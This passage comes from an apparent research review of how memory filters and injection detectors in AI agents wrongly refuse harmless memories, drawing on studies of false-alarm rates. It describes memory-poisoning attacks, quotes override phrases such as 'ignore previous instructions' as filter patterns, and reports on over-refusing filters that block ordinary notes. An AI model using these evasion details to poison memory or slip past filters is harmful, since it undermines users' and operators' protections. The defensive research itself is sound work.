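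Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested whether an incomplete memory can be worse than an empty one. He led models to add up a sum wrongly, such as a shopping bill, and then saved a note with the wrong total but without the prices. Later he told the models where the mistake was. They abstained when their memory was empty, but four of the eight repeated the wrong total when they had the incomplete note. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic still abstained with the note, unless they had to fill in a form with no option to decline. On that form, they entered the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases with the note and never with an empty memory.

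Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents act through software tools. The four leading models took the wrong action at most 7% of the time when they could refer the case to someone else. Without that option, three of them made the error. An order form with a required dose field would put the assistant in a similar position, although the notes in Kwon's study were incomplete because they had been summarised, not filtered.

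Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence may not stop it from using another memory in place of the refused one. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that this instruction worked in small models when the evidence was missing, but not when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer. An outdated dose in memory is closer to the second case.

Such instructions do reduce fallback on general knowledge. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models three-part questions on topics such as visas and university admission, with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and admit gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The study had only 30 cases, and a stricter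 judge put the last two figures at 2% and 9%. Still, the effect is so large that fallback seems to depend mainly on the designer's instructions. The added sentence had a small drawback for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

### "You never mentioned it"

A model can also treat a missing note as evidence that nothing happened. Suppose the filter refused the owner's remark about Martin Hale, and the bookkeeper asks whether the owner ever mentioned him. The agent can truthfully reply that it has no note of such a remark. If it replies that the owner never mentioned Hale, that is false, and the bookkeeper may take it as permission to pay.

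*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tested whether models can tell when a missing item means "no" and when it means "we don't know." In one example, the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the listed titles contains it. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the right answer is "no." If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the right answer is "we don't know." Min and colleagues built 2,500 such pairs. The two cases in each pair have the same question and listed facts, and differ only in what the model can tell about the list's coverage.

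With a plain prompt, the three models tested answered "no" in 37% to 76% of the cases where they should have said "unknown". The cases were hardest when only the type of source suggested that the list was incomplete. Under four prompts, the models recognised at most 28% of these as unknown, although they answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the matching complete lists. Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved overall accuracy but didn't solve this problem.

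A filtered memory store without tombstones may contain even fewer signs that it is incomplete than a page of search results does, so an agent using one will probably sometimes claim falsely that a user never mentioned something. How often this would happen is uncertain, because Min and colleagues tested small models on supplied lists and documents rather than on agents' memories.

The same errors also occur without any filter, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence that a filter refused a memory. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory system that answered "not mentioned" even though the evidence was in its store. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), a system recalled a user's tree-nut allergy when asked about it, but then recommended macarons, which contain almonds, because an indirect question failed to retrieve the allergy. *MemTrace* (2026) found that systems often failed to correct a user's false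 assumption even when their memory contradicted it.

### A test on group decisions

In the mechanism described so far, uneven refusals change which notes survive, and those notes change what the agent does. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested the second effect in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. In their experiment, four agents share facts about a choice between three options, such as suppliers of hospital scanners. A memory policy then keeps some of the facts, up to about 60% of the full text, and a model chooses an option using only those facts.

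Each of the 60 tasks has 12 true facts. Five support the best option, three favour a competitor and four are irrelevant. Imel and colleagues score an option by adding a point for each favourable fact and subtracting one for each unfavourable fact, so the best option leads by two points when all the facts are counted. Their main policies keep either the facts that the fewest agents stated, the facts stated first, the facts relevant to the decision, or a random selection.

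Accuracy depended closely on the best option's lead among the facts that remained. With Qwen2.5-7B as the decision-maker, accuracy was 13.5% when the best option trailed by two points, 76.0% when it led by two, and 96.2% when it led by four or more. Results with Llama 3.1 8B were almost identical. At a given lead, the policy that produced it had no detectable effect on accuracy.

In the scanner task, the best supplier is Ostrava and its main competitor is Hallum. Two of the twelve facts are that Hallum took nine days to answer urgent repair calls and that it raised its invoices by 11% after the first year. If a filter refused both, perhaps because they criticise a named company, Hallum would tie with Ostrava, even though the store would still hold the other ten facts and no false statements. This follows from the published scoring, but Imel and colleagues didn't test a safety filter.

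Screening facts for relevance doesn't preserve the balance between helpful and misleading facts, because a misleading fact can be as relevant as a helpful one. In tasks where all the agents had the misleading facts but only one had the helpful ones, a policy with perfect information about relevance scored 23 to 31 points lower than the policy that kept the rarest facts. A write filter that judges each note separately doesn't preserve the balance either.

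The same tasks show that losing notes can help. Qwen chose correctly 54.4% of the time when it had every fact, but 96.7% of the time when it had only the rarest facts. Selecting the rarest facts had removed nearly all the misleading ones. The full list also put Qwen at a disadvantage because it labeled each fact with the names of the agents who had stated it, and Qwen gave extra weight to facts with many names. A refusal can therefore make a decision better or worse, depending on whether the lost evidence supported the right choice.

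These results strongly suggest that the balance of surviving evidence can determine a decision. Two larger DeepSeek models also did better or worse with the rarest facts depending on who held the misleading ones. But the tasks were designed so that simply counting facts gives the right answer, which is rarely true of real decisions. The experiments also don't show whether safety filters remove one side's evidence more often than the other's.

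### When refusals cause no bias

Many refusals make no difference to later answers, most simply because no later question needs the refused note. In the tasks just described, Qwen reached its 96.7% with memories in which, on average, four of the nine facts were irrelevant, so losing those four would probably have changed little.

A refusal also does little harm if another note records the same fact and doesn't contain what triggered the filter. In the medication example, suppose each fact appears in two notes and the filter judges each note independently. The chance of losing a fact then falls from 20% to 4%, and the chance that the store has all three facts for the ibuprofen question rises from 51% to 88%. Redundancy may partly explain why Owolabi and colleagues' targeted filter discarded so many notes but lost so few facts. Many of the notes it discarded also had no support in the source.

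Some agents make little use of their memories anyway. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with three different memory systems and without memory on 40 shopping tasks, each with six connected steps. Mem0 raised the share of steps that GPT-5.5 completed from 17.8% to 34.3%, but made no difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Acontext retrieved the most notes but used the smallest share of them, about 15% compared with Mem0's 84%. In a system like Acontext, refusing a few more notes would probably have little effect on average.

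Finally, a filter that refuses every kind of note at the same rate loses information without biasing the store. If the 14.75 refusals in the medication example fell evenly on all 1,000 notes, an agent answering a question that needs three notes would find all of them 95.6% of the time, whatever the subject. Equal refusal rates across topics don't rule out bias, because the filter may still refuse notes on one side of a topic more often, as with the side effects. Even a filter that refuses every kind of note equally is unbiased only on average over many stores, because in any one store it may refuse the only note about a penicillin allergy.

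## How many harmless memories do filters refuse in ordinary use?

The share of harmless memories refused depends heavily on the filter and the kind of text it screens. In the most direct test so far, which used casual conversation, write filters refused 0% to 0.4% of harmless messages. In an experiment with a medical-records agent, another filter refused every candidate memory, including the harmless ones. Injection detectors that screen the output of software tools vary almost as widely in how much harmless text they flag.

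### A test without attackers

Most studies of memory defences plant hostile notes and count how many get through, which is weak evidence of how filters behave when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik instead gave an agent ordinary conversations from LoCoMo, a widely used test set for long-term memory. Because these contained no attacks, every refusal was a false rejection.

He used the first 150 messages from each of the first five of LoCoMo's ten conversations, 750 messages in all. LoCoMo's questions cover the full conversations, so he kept only the 255 whose evidence fell within those messages. Of these, 200 ask about facts in the conversation. The other 55 ask about things the conversation doesn't support, so the right response is to decline to answer.

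Bhowmik compared an agent without filters to agents with one of four defences and to an agent with all four. The defences were the three write filters described earlier (text patterns, the provenance rule and a language model) and the read filter. Everything else stayed the same, including the memory software, the answering prompt and the model that graded the answers. He ran each version three times because the agent's output varied slightly even at the setting meant to make it repeatable.

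It was important to use the same model throughout, because changing the model also changed accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, the agent with the read filter answered with GPT-4o-mini while the unfiltered agent used a Gemini model, and the filter appeared to lower accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Bhowmik later ran GPT-4o-mini without a filter and found that the change of model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, about two thirds of the apparent drop.

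### What the write filters refused

Over three runs, each write filter screened 2,250 messages. The pattern filter and the provenance rule refused none of them. The provenance rule could not have refused any, because LoCoMo doesn't record where a message came from and the software treated every message as the user's. Its result therefore doesn't show how often the rule would refuse harmless memories in agents that also read email or web pages.

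The language model refused 9 of the 2,250 messages (0.4%). It refused the same three messages in each run, so the evidence is three refusals among 750 different messages. If we treat the messages as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 1.2%. The same calculation for the pattern filter gives an upper limit of about 0.5%. Because the language model repeated its mistakes, submitting a refused message again would probably not help.

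These rates are per message, and without a filter the agent saved between 162 and 253 notes from each set of 150 messages. The share of notes lost could therefore be higher or lower than 0.4%.

Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy from any defence, but his 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points on either side of each estimate, so he could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. He had almost no chance of detecting a direct loss from the write filters. If each of the 200 factual questions depends on one message, and these messages are spread evenly over the 750, three refusals would remove the evidence for 0.8 questions on average, or 0.4 percentage points.

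### Why one refused message can seem to help

Accuracy rose by 4.7 points (95% interval, 0.4 to 9.1) with the language model as write filter. Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because refusing a message also changes the notes that the software extracts from later messages. In one conversation, the agent saved 253 notes without a filter and 268 when the filter refused a single message. Only 31% of its answers then matched the unfiltered agent's word for word, compared with 100% under the pattern filter. In another conversation, one refusal reduced the number of saved notes from 225 to between 210 and 216.

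The gain also comes from very few questions. In the conversation with the largest rise, the agent answered 22 of 25 factual questions correctly with the filter and 20 without it. In a fourth conversation, the score rose from 16 or 17 correct answers out of 33 to 18, even though the filter refused nothing.

In that fourth conversation, neither filter refused a message, yet accuracy was 6.1 points higher with the pattern filter than without a filter, and 9.1 points higher with the provenance rule. The stores differed by chance because the agent extracted somewhat different notes each time.

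The 4.7-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant when Bhowmik treated the conversation as the unit of analysis (p = 0.125). The two idle filters changed accuracy by less than one point on average across all five conversations. But in the three conversations where the language model refused a message, repeated runs without a refusal produced nearly identical stores, so the idle filters' results reflect little of the variation that a changed store can cause. Each refusal gave the agent a new store, which happened to suit the questions a little better.

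The date can also change the store. Mem0, the memory software in this experiment, writes the current date into the instructions for extracting notes. When Bhowmik built stores from the same conversation on different days, the stores matched on at most 47 of the 150 messages. Researchers who compare a filtered agent with an unfiltered one may therefore mistake an effect of the date for an effect of the filter unless they use the same date for both.

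### How accuracy hides missing evidence

The read filter withheld far more than the write filters did. It made ten judgements for each question, 7,650 in all, and dropped a note in 169 of them (2.2%). As a result, 14.9% of questions lost at least one note, but accuracy changed by only +0.6 points (95% interval −2.6 to +3.8).

An outside annotator examined 50 of the drops without knowing how they had affected the answers, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. Only 2 of the 50 drops had any justification in the note's content. Of the other 48, 22 removed a note unrelated to the question and 26 removed a relevant one. The unfiltered agent answered correctly and the filtered agent answered wrongly in just 3 of those 26 cases.

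An agent can lose a relevant note without its accuracy score falling. Another retrieved note may contain the same information, or the agent may have been going to get the question wrong anyway. Even the unfiltered agent answered only 49% to 80% of the factual questions correctly, depending on the conversation. Gains can also cancel losses, because the score reflects only the net change. With the read filter, four factual questions went from right to wrong and six went from wrong to right. On the 55 questions where the agent should decline to answer, losing evidence can't do much harm, and an agent with an empty memory would probably do very well.

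Refusing a memory can also affect an agent's answers to questions that no benchmark contains. Bhowmik recommends reporting both the agent's accuracy and how often the filter withholds harmless material.

The read filter withheld harmless material more than five times as often as the write filter that used the same language model. Bhowmik suggests that the read filter made more mistakes because it had less context, but the two filters also had different prompts, so his experiment can't isolate the cause. If he is right, write filters that judge extracted notes probably refuse more harmless material than the 0.4% he measured, because they also see fragments with little context. He didn't test any filters of that kind.

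### A filter that refused everything

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter filter on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database code. The filter gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1 and saves only those with high scores. The score depends on whether the code is safe, is relevant to the question and produces an answer that matches a reference answer. The filter also looks for phrases that redirect one patient's records to another's, such as "use patient Y instead".

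Sunil and colleagues sent the agent 101 attack queries containing such redirections. When GPT-4o-mini served as both the agent and its guard, 23 candidate memories reached the filter. All scored 0.4 or lower, so the filter refused them and the memory stayed empty. The researchers say the refused memories included harmless ones but give no count.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles, the same filter saved 82 of 151 candidate notes, each with a perfect score of 1.0. Of the saved notes, 54 came from attacks and 28 were harmless. Sunil and colleagues don't break down the 69 refused notes, but if each attack query produced at most one note, at most 47 of the refused notes came from attacks and at least 22 were harmless. The filter would then have refused at least 44% of the harmless notes (22 of 50) while saving more than half of the notes from attacks.

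Both runs show that a filter can reject a lot of harmless material, that changing the model can completely alter the filter's behaviour, and that a high refusal rate doesn't guarantee protection. They don't show how the filter would behave in ordinary use, because attackers supplied much of the traffic.

### False alarms on what tools return

Researchers have more data on injection detectors that screen what an agent reads, such as emails, web pages and database records. An agent can't remember material that a detector has removed, although these detectors aren't strictly write filters. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 97 office and travel tasks, with a ProtectAI detector that screened every tool's output and stopped the agent whenever it flagged an injection. With no attacks, the detector reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

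Newer, more capable agents haven't made this detector safer to use, because it removes text before the agent can read it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 60 harder tasks. With no attack, GPT-5.1 completed 37 tasks without a detector, 33 with Meta's Prompt Guard 2, seven with PIGuard and one with ProtectAI's detector. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 43 without a detector, 42 with Prompt Guard 2 and none with ProtectAI's.

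Li and colleagues deliberately made their tasks hard for detectors. To complete each task, the agent has to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. Real work includes such instructions too, but probably not in every task.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured false alarms more directly. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for the tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench without any attack, then ran fifteen detectors on the resulting 339 and 1,533 tool outputs, all known to be harmless. The table shows results for four of the detectors, in per cent. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo attacks each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of harmless outputs.

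| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks with a false alarm | τ-bench outputs flagged | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 |

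High false alarm rates are therefore avoidable. In these tests, the detectors with few false alarms also caught far more attacks at the strict threshold. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more attacks past it.

The results also show that a detector's false alarm rate on one kind of text can be a poor guide to its rate on another. ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but two thirds of the records in τ-bench. When a tool reported that a password had been updated, PIGuard gave the message its highest possible injection score. PIGuard was reacting partly to format, since removing the field labels from a related set of outputs cut its false alarms from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed how many attacks it caught. PIGuard had rarely flagged harmless inputs in the memory benchmark of Dash and colleagues.

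For memory, the share of outputs flagged is more relevant than the share of tasks stopped, because a write filter can refuse a note without ending the task. Even that share is only a rough guide, because many tool outputs, such as a password confirmation, contain nothing worth remembering. A filter that runs after extraction also receives short sentences instead of raw records, so it may raise fewer false alarms about format, though Liu didn't test detectors on extracted notes.

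### How far friendly conversation represents other work

In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated LoCoMo's conversations with pairs of language models, each given a personality and a timeline of life events, and human annotators checked and edited them. *RecMem* (2026), a study of another memory system, describes the dialogue as casual and "life-sharing", in contrast to the usual exchanges between a user and an agent. Friends talking about their lives have little reason to paste in error logs, issue commands or quote an attack.

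Bhowmik's pattern filter blocks messages that match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and "system prompt", which people often use at work for harmless reasons. A security analyst might want her agent to remember that a phishing email contained the first phrase, and a software developer might tell his agent that the refund policy has moved into the system prompt. If the patterns are as simple as these phrases, the filter would refuse both messages. It refused nothing in LoCoMo because nobody in those conversations used such phrases.

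Medical and legal work involves many instructions that replace earlier ones. A hospital that finds two records for one patient may tell staff to stop using the first and use the second instead. Sunil and colleagues' filter looks for almost exactly this wording, because their attackers used it. A lawyer may write that the client has withdrawn her offer and that everyone should disregard the previous letter. A language model checking for attacks could flag this as suspicious, though how often this would happen is unknown.

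Bhowmik's experiment also omits filters that refuse a message because of its subject, as a moderation filter may do with drugs or violence. His four defences look for attacks or untrustworthy content instead. We therefore can't use his results to estimate how many harmless notes a subject-based filter would refuse in a clinic or a criminal law practice.

His 0.4% is a reasonable first estimate for a companion or personal assistant whose filter uses a language model to look for attacks in whole messages. It is probably too low for medical, legal or security work, which contains more of the language these filters look for. Gao and colleagues also warn that aggressive filtering may block "benign but unusual user memories". But none of these studies tested a write filter on ordinary professional work, so we can't say whether the true rate there is 1% or 30%. Liu advises teams to measure false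 alarms on their own agent's tool outputs, and the same advice would apply to candidate memories.

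## Which true memories are refused most often?

Filters on memory writes seem most likely to refuse a true memory when its wording resembles an attack, when it comes from a source the system distrusts, when nothing else confirms it, or when the conversation only implied it. Researchers have measured the effects of source, confirmation and implied facts in test memory systems. The evidence on whether a memory's topic matters is weaker, because it comes mostly from classifiers that screen prompts, social media posts and tool outputs. No published study appears to have measured whether filters leave gaps in a deployed agent's memory on particular topics, so the claim that they do is inferred from these classifiers' errors.

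### Words that detectors associate with attacks

Many injection detectors react to words that are common in attacks, whatever the sentence means. The usual test for this is NotInject, which appeared in 2024 alongside a detector called InjecGuard. It has 339 harmless sentences designed to contain such words, so every flag is a false alarm.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) ran several screens on NotInject and on 750 artificial notes that resemble what an agent would normally save. One screen was Aegis, Karunanidhi's own open-source memory software, which combines fixed rules with an optional language model. The table shows the percentage of each kind of text that the screens flagged. The last column covers 250 genuine attacks, in which someone had hidden instructions in a tool's output.

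| Screen | Harmless text with attack words | Ordinary notes | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 66.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.1 | 0.1 | 67.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 3.5 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| Aegis, rules only | 1.5 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Aegis with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 83.2 |

ProtectAI's detector flagged NotInject's sentences, which are harmless but contain words common in attacks, more than ten times as often as ordinary notes. Karunanidhi infers that a memory system using the detector would refuse about two in five harmless memories about security and be unable to remember its own configuration. However, NotInject's sentences aren't memories and needn't be about security. The two language models flagged far fewer of these sentences and caught at least as many attacks, so a designer doesn't have to accept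 a false-alarm rate as high as ProtectAI's.

At least some safety classifiers raise more false alarms when a harmless sentence contains more suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared general safety classifiers on NotInject and found that Granite flagged 1.77% of sentences with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other classifiers flagged none.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on text about security. The best detector flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in data like its training set, but it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that mention security, system prompts or instructions, taken from public collections. In one training run, 32.1% of the harmless prompts in the wider stress test scored at least 0.9 out of 1 as likely attacks, and hardly any scored in the middle, so raising the threshold would have prevented few of these false alarms.

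A plain list of patterns had the same weakness. In the main test, it caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless text. But in the stress test, it flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts, because the vocabulary of the subject was enough to trigger it.

The same study is one of the few to compare professional fields. Shire and Kim gave two smaller detectors 250 harmless texts from each of four fields. Both flagged about 25% of the legal texts, which came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights, but only about 1% of the financial texts and almost none of the medical ones. One detector's legal rate varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figure is uncertain, and neither detector is a commercial product. Still, a filter with these rates would refuse many of a law firm's true memories and almost none of a clinic's. Medical notes are probably more at risk from moderation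 and privacy rules than from injection detectors.

Formatting can trigger a detector in documents as well as in tool outputs. Liu tested PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of the harmless excerpts from README files, the documentation that comes with software, but only 5.6% after Liu removed the markup for tables, badges and links. A developer who pastes a formatted page into a conversation may therefore lose a memory that she would have kept if she had described the page in her own words.

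Better training examples reduce false alarms, but it is unclear how far the benefit extends. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. Adding such texts to the training data, labelled as harmless, cut this to 3–16%, and the rate of false alarms stayed low in new applications. Shire and Kim tried something similar with harmless examples they wrote themselves, which nearly eliminated false alarms on text in the same style but left most of them on prompts from public collections. An operator would probably need examples that resemble the agent's own notes.

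Combining detectors causes more true memories to be refused. *WAInjectBench* (2025) found that when several detectors screen the same text, their joint false alarm rate is nearly the sum of their separate rates, because each tends to flag different harmless text. If one write filter wrongly refuses 2% of notes and another 3%, using both could wrongly refuse nearly 5%, and the refused notes would cover more subjects.

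### Identity terms and sensitive subjects

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with five million queries. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, slurs that a group had reclaimed, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. They also missed much of the hate speech that used coded language.

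Language models used for moderation still misjudge reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on uses of three slurs, some reclaimed and some derogatory. Members of the communities the slurs target had labelled each use. No system reliably agreed with their labels, and all eight did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Chance and Chang argue that giving the models definitions can't correct these errors, because the judgement depends on context.

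Suppose a user tells her assistant that strangers shouted antisemitic abuse at her outside her synagogue, and asks it to plan another route in future. The software might propose the note "User was harassed outside her synagogue; avoid that street." The extraction step has dropped the abusive words, which should help, but it has kept the identity terms that moderation services react to and removed much of the context that would show the note to be harmless. A moderation filter could therefore refuse notes about some users' lives more often than others', although neither audit tested memories.

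Legitimate work can also resemble a dangerous request. AgentHarm tests agents on 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier safety guards refused between 28% and 85% of the harmless tasks. The paper's own guard, which stores a description of similar but acceptable requests with each blocking rule, refused 7% to 14%. These guards decided whether an agent should accept a task, not whether it should remember something. If a write filter made the same errors, a penetration tester or a crime novelist would lose far more notes than someone planning holidays. There is even less evidence about harmless notes on health or sex, since these studies concern hate speech and dangerous tasks.

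Karunanidhi's test of Aegis comes closest to measuring which true memories a filter refuses most often. The screen refused 109 (0.088%) of the 124,462 exchanges loaded from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory, and flagged each one as a leaked credential. All 109 came from conversations about configuring software that contained strings resembling passwords. Karunanidhi doesn't report how many conversations were about configuration, so we can't calculate the refusal rate for that subject. None of the refused exchanges came from a session containing the answer to a test question, so the benchmark score would not have revealed the loss.

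### True facts from distrusted sources

A system can treat the same text differently depending on how its source is labeled. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's study, accepts a source label for each text. It flagged 85.6% of harmless records from a customer-service benchmark when they were labeled "other", but only 4.4% when they were correctly labeled as tool output.

Karunanidhi shows how such labels can make true memories impossible to retrieve. The study began with an attack in which a language model wrote three short exchanges for each of 120 LongMemEval questions. The exchanges stated a false answer in ordinary words, for instance that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when she had 20. Aegis refused none of these 360 false memories. They made up only 1.2% of the store but reduced the agent's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. Karunanidhi argues that no filter could reliably catch them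 from their text alone, because their only flaw is that they are false.

The defence therefore has to come from somewhere else, and Aegis uses provenance. When it saves a memory, it labels what the user says as internal, and it labels tool outputs, web pages and messages from other agents as untrusted. When it retrieves memories, it ranks them by a score. Leaving out terms for age and past usefulness,

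score = a × similarity + b × trust

where similarity measures how close the memory is to the question, and trust is 0.7 for internal memories and 0 for untrusted ones. Aegis originally used a = 0.60 and b = 0.15. An untrusted memory could then outrank an internal one if its similarity was higher by more than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence did practically nothing. Accuracy was 0.317 with it and 0.300 without it.

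Karunanidhi then changed the weights to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the required advantage to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 0.475, but the new weights also applied to true memories from untrusted sources. To measure the effect on them, Karunanidhi removed the false memories and labelled the exchanges that contained the answers as untrusted. Accuracy was 0.858 with the trust term switched off and 0.0417 with the new weights. With the new weights, the agent retrieved no memory containing an answer for any of the 120 questions.

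The invoice agent from earlier shows why. Suppose the news about Martin Hale's closed account arrived in an email, so the note about it is untrusted, and the note's similarity to the bookkeeper's question is 0.9. An irrelevant note from the owner has a similarity of 0.5. The email note scores 0.54 and the owner's note 0.405 under the original weights, but the new weights change those scores to 0.405 and 0.47. Aegis retrieved fifteen memories per question, and a store with a few hundred notes on related subjects will usually have fifteen that score higher than the email note.

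Aegis saves the true memory here rather than refusing it. The loss occurs later, when the system ranks memories, because of a label it attached when it saved them. An operator who noticed the problem could recover everything by changing the weights, whereas a write filter such as Bhowmik's provenance rule would lose the same facts permanently.

This test was deliberately extreme, since few agents depend on untrusted sources for every answer. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so an agent that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted sources would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. An agent that mainly reads email, searches the web or works with other agents could lose much more. The failure was usually visible, as the agent said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers in this test.

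### Claims that nothing else confirms

Some memory systems save a claim only if something else supports it. This makes most sense when several agents share a store, because one false claim can mislead all of them. It is also hard to do well, because an agent repeating what it read in the store can look like independent support.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to test such rules. In each run, six agents read invented sources over six rounds and propose claims for a shared store, and a rule determines which claims are admitted. A separate model then answers a question from the store alone. The researchers ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the range across the models, in per cent.

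| Rule | True claims admitted | False claims admitted | Correct final answers | False final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 65–77 | 32–47 |
| Require two independent sources | 5–13 | 12–31 | 17 | 11–18 |
| Require an authoritative source | 13–48 | 12–16 | 58–65 | 6–9 |

The rule that required two independent sources refused at least 87% of true claims, and with every model it admitted a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. The experiment's design partly explains that difference. The rule admitted claims only in the 40 of 100 scenarios where one agent received two sources in the same round. The claim was false in 30 of those scenarios and true in 10, so the rule had many more chances to admit a false claim.

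The results show that the rule responds more to the form of the evidence than to whether the claim is true. It counted sources with nearly identical wording as one, so it refused every word-for-word copy, whether the claim was true or false. If someone had reworded the copy, the rule usually counted it as a second source and admitted the claim. The rule admitted every true claim that had independent support from a second source in the same round, but it also admitted 90% of the false claims with such support.

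A personal assistant with this rule would do badly on the facts that matter most to its user. The user might mention a penicillin allergy once, and no other source would ever confirm it. This is an inference directly from the rule, since Li and colleagues studied teams of agents, not personal assistants.

Admitting claims only from recent, authoritative sources, and only when nothing contradicted them, worked much better. The final answers were correct nearly as often as when the store admitted everything, and false much less often. The rule did well because many scenarios supplied a source of the right type. In the mixed scenarios, where an agent needs a background fact to make sense of something it learns later, the rule admitted no claims and the final model gave no correct answers. The rule was also easy to get around. When the researchers labelled a reworded false claim as an official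 register entry, the final model repeated it in 70% of scenarios.

The benchmark also included A-MemGuard, a published defence that checks whether a new memory is consistent with other evidence. In this test, it compared each claim with the sources the agent had cited and with the five most similar notes in the store. It rejected almost no false claims from three of the models and only 18% from Llama, because the invented sources supported them. With Claude Opus 5, it withheld about half of all the claims the agents proposed, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones. The other withheld claims asserted neither the true nor the false answer.

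### Facts that nobody stated outright

Language models sometimes get a detail wrong when they extract a note from a conversation, so some filters check each note against that conversation. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) has a model rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the conversation supports the note. The filter repeats this five times and saves the note if the average rating is at least 0.7.

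They tested the filter on pairs of facts, one correct and one with a single detail changed, such as a move from Germany instead of Sweden. How many of the correct facts it saved depended heavily on the text:

- It saved all of them when the source was a short artificial document, such as a recipe or a library record.
- It saved 93% when the facts were explicit statements that speakers had made about themselves, such as having worked as a nurse for ten years.
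- It saved only 58% when the facts came from LoCoMo's long conversations.

The LoCoMo result was similar with three other models, which saved between 52% and 68%. Zhang and Li attribute this to the prompt asking for explicit support, while facts in LoCoMo are often implicit or spread over many messages. This is plausible, but they didn't vary explicitness separately, and the LoCoMo conversations are also much longer. The test used only 50 pairs of facts from these conversations.

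The filter refused 42% of the correct facts while reducing the share of false facts among those it saved from 50% to 34%. Question-answering scores on these conversations hardly changed, but the researchers had put the correct facts into the store beforehand, so the scores couldn't reflect the loss. Zhang and Li note that in real use the refused facts would be lost permanently, and they recommend the filter for notes drawn from documents and tools rather than from long conversations.

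Suppose a user says, "Thursdays are out, that's dialysis." A good assistant would remember that she has kidney disease and consider it when she asks for a high-protein meal plan. But she never said she has kidney disease, and a filter that requires explicit support may refuse the memory. People often speak indirectly about illness, money and family trouble, so a filter that only checks how a fact was expressed could still leave the agent with fewer memories of those subjects, though nobody has tested this.

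### Subjects that designers exclude on purpose

Designers also exclude some true memories deliberately. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it was steering the assistant away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. OpenAI has changed the feature considerably since then, so the exact rule may be different now. Other memory systems, including Mem0 and Amazon's, can also exclude personal data.

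There are strong privacy reasons not to store health information. A stored diagnosis can come up in an unrelated conversation, perhaps while a colleague is looking at the screen. Other agents may share the store, and an attacker who breaks into it gets everything. Many users who mention an illness to get advice don't expect the assistant to keep a record of it.

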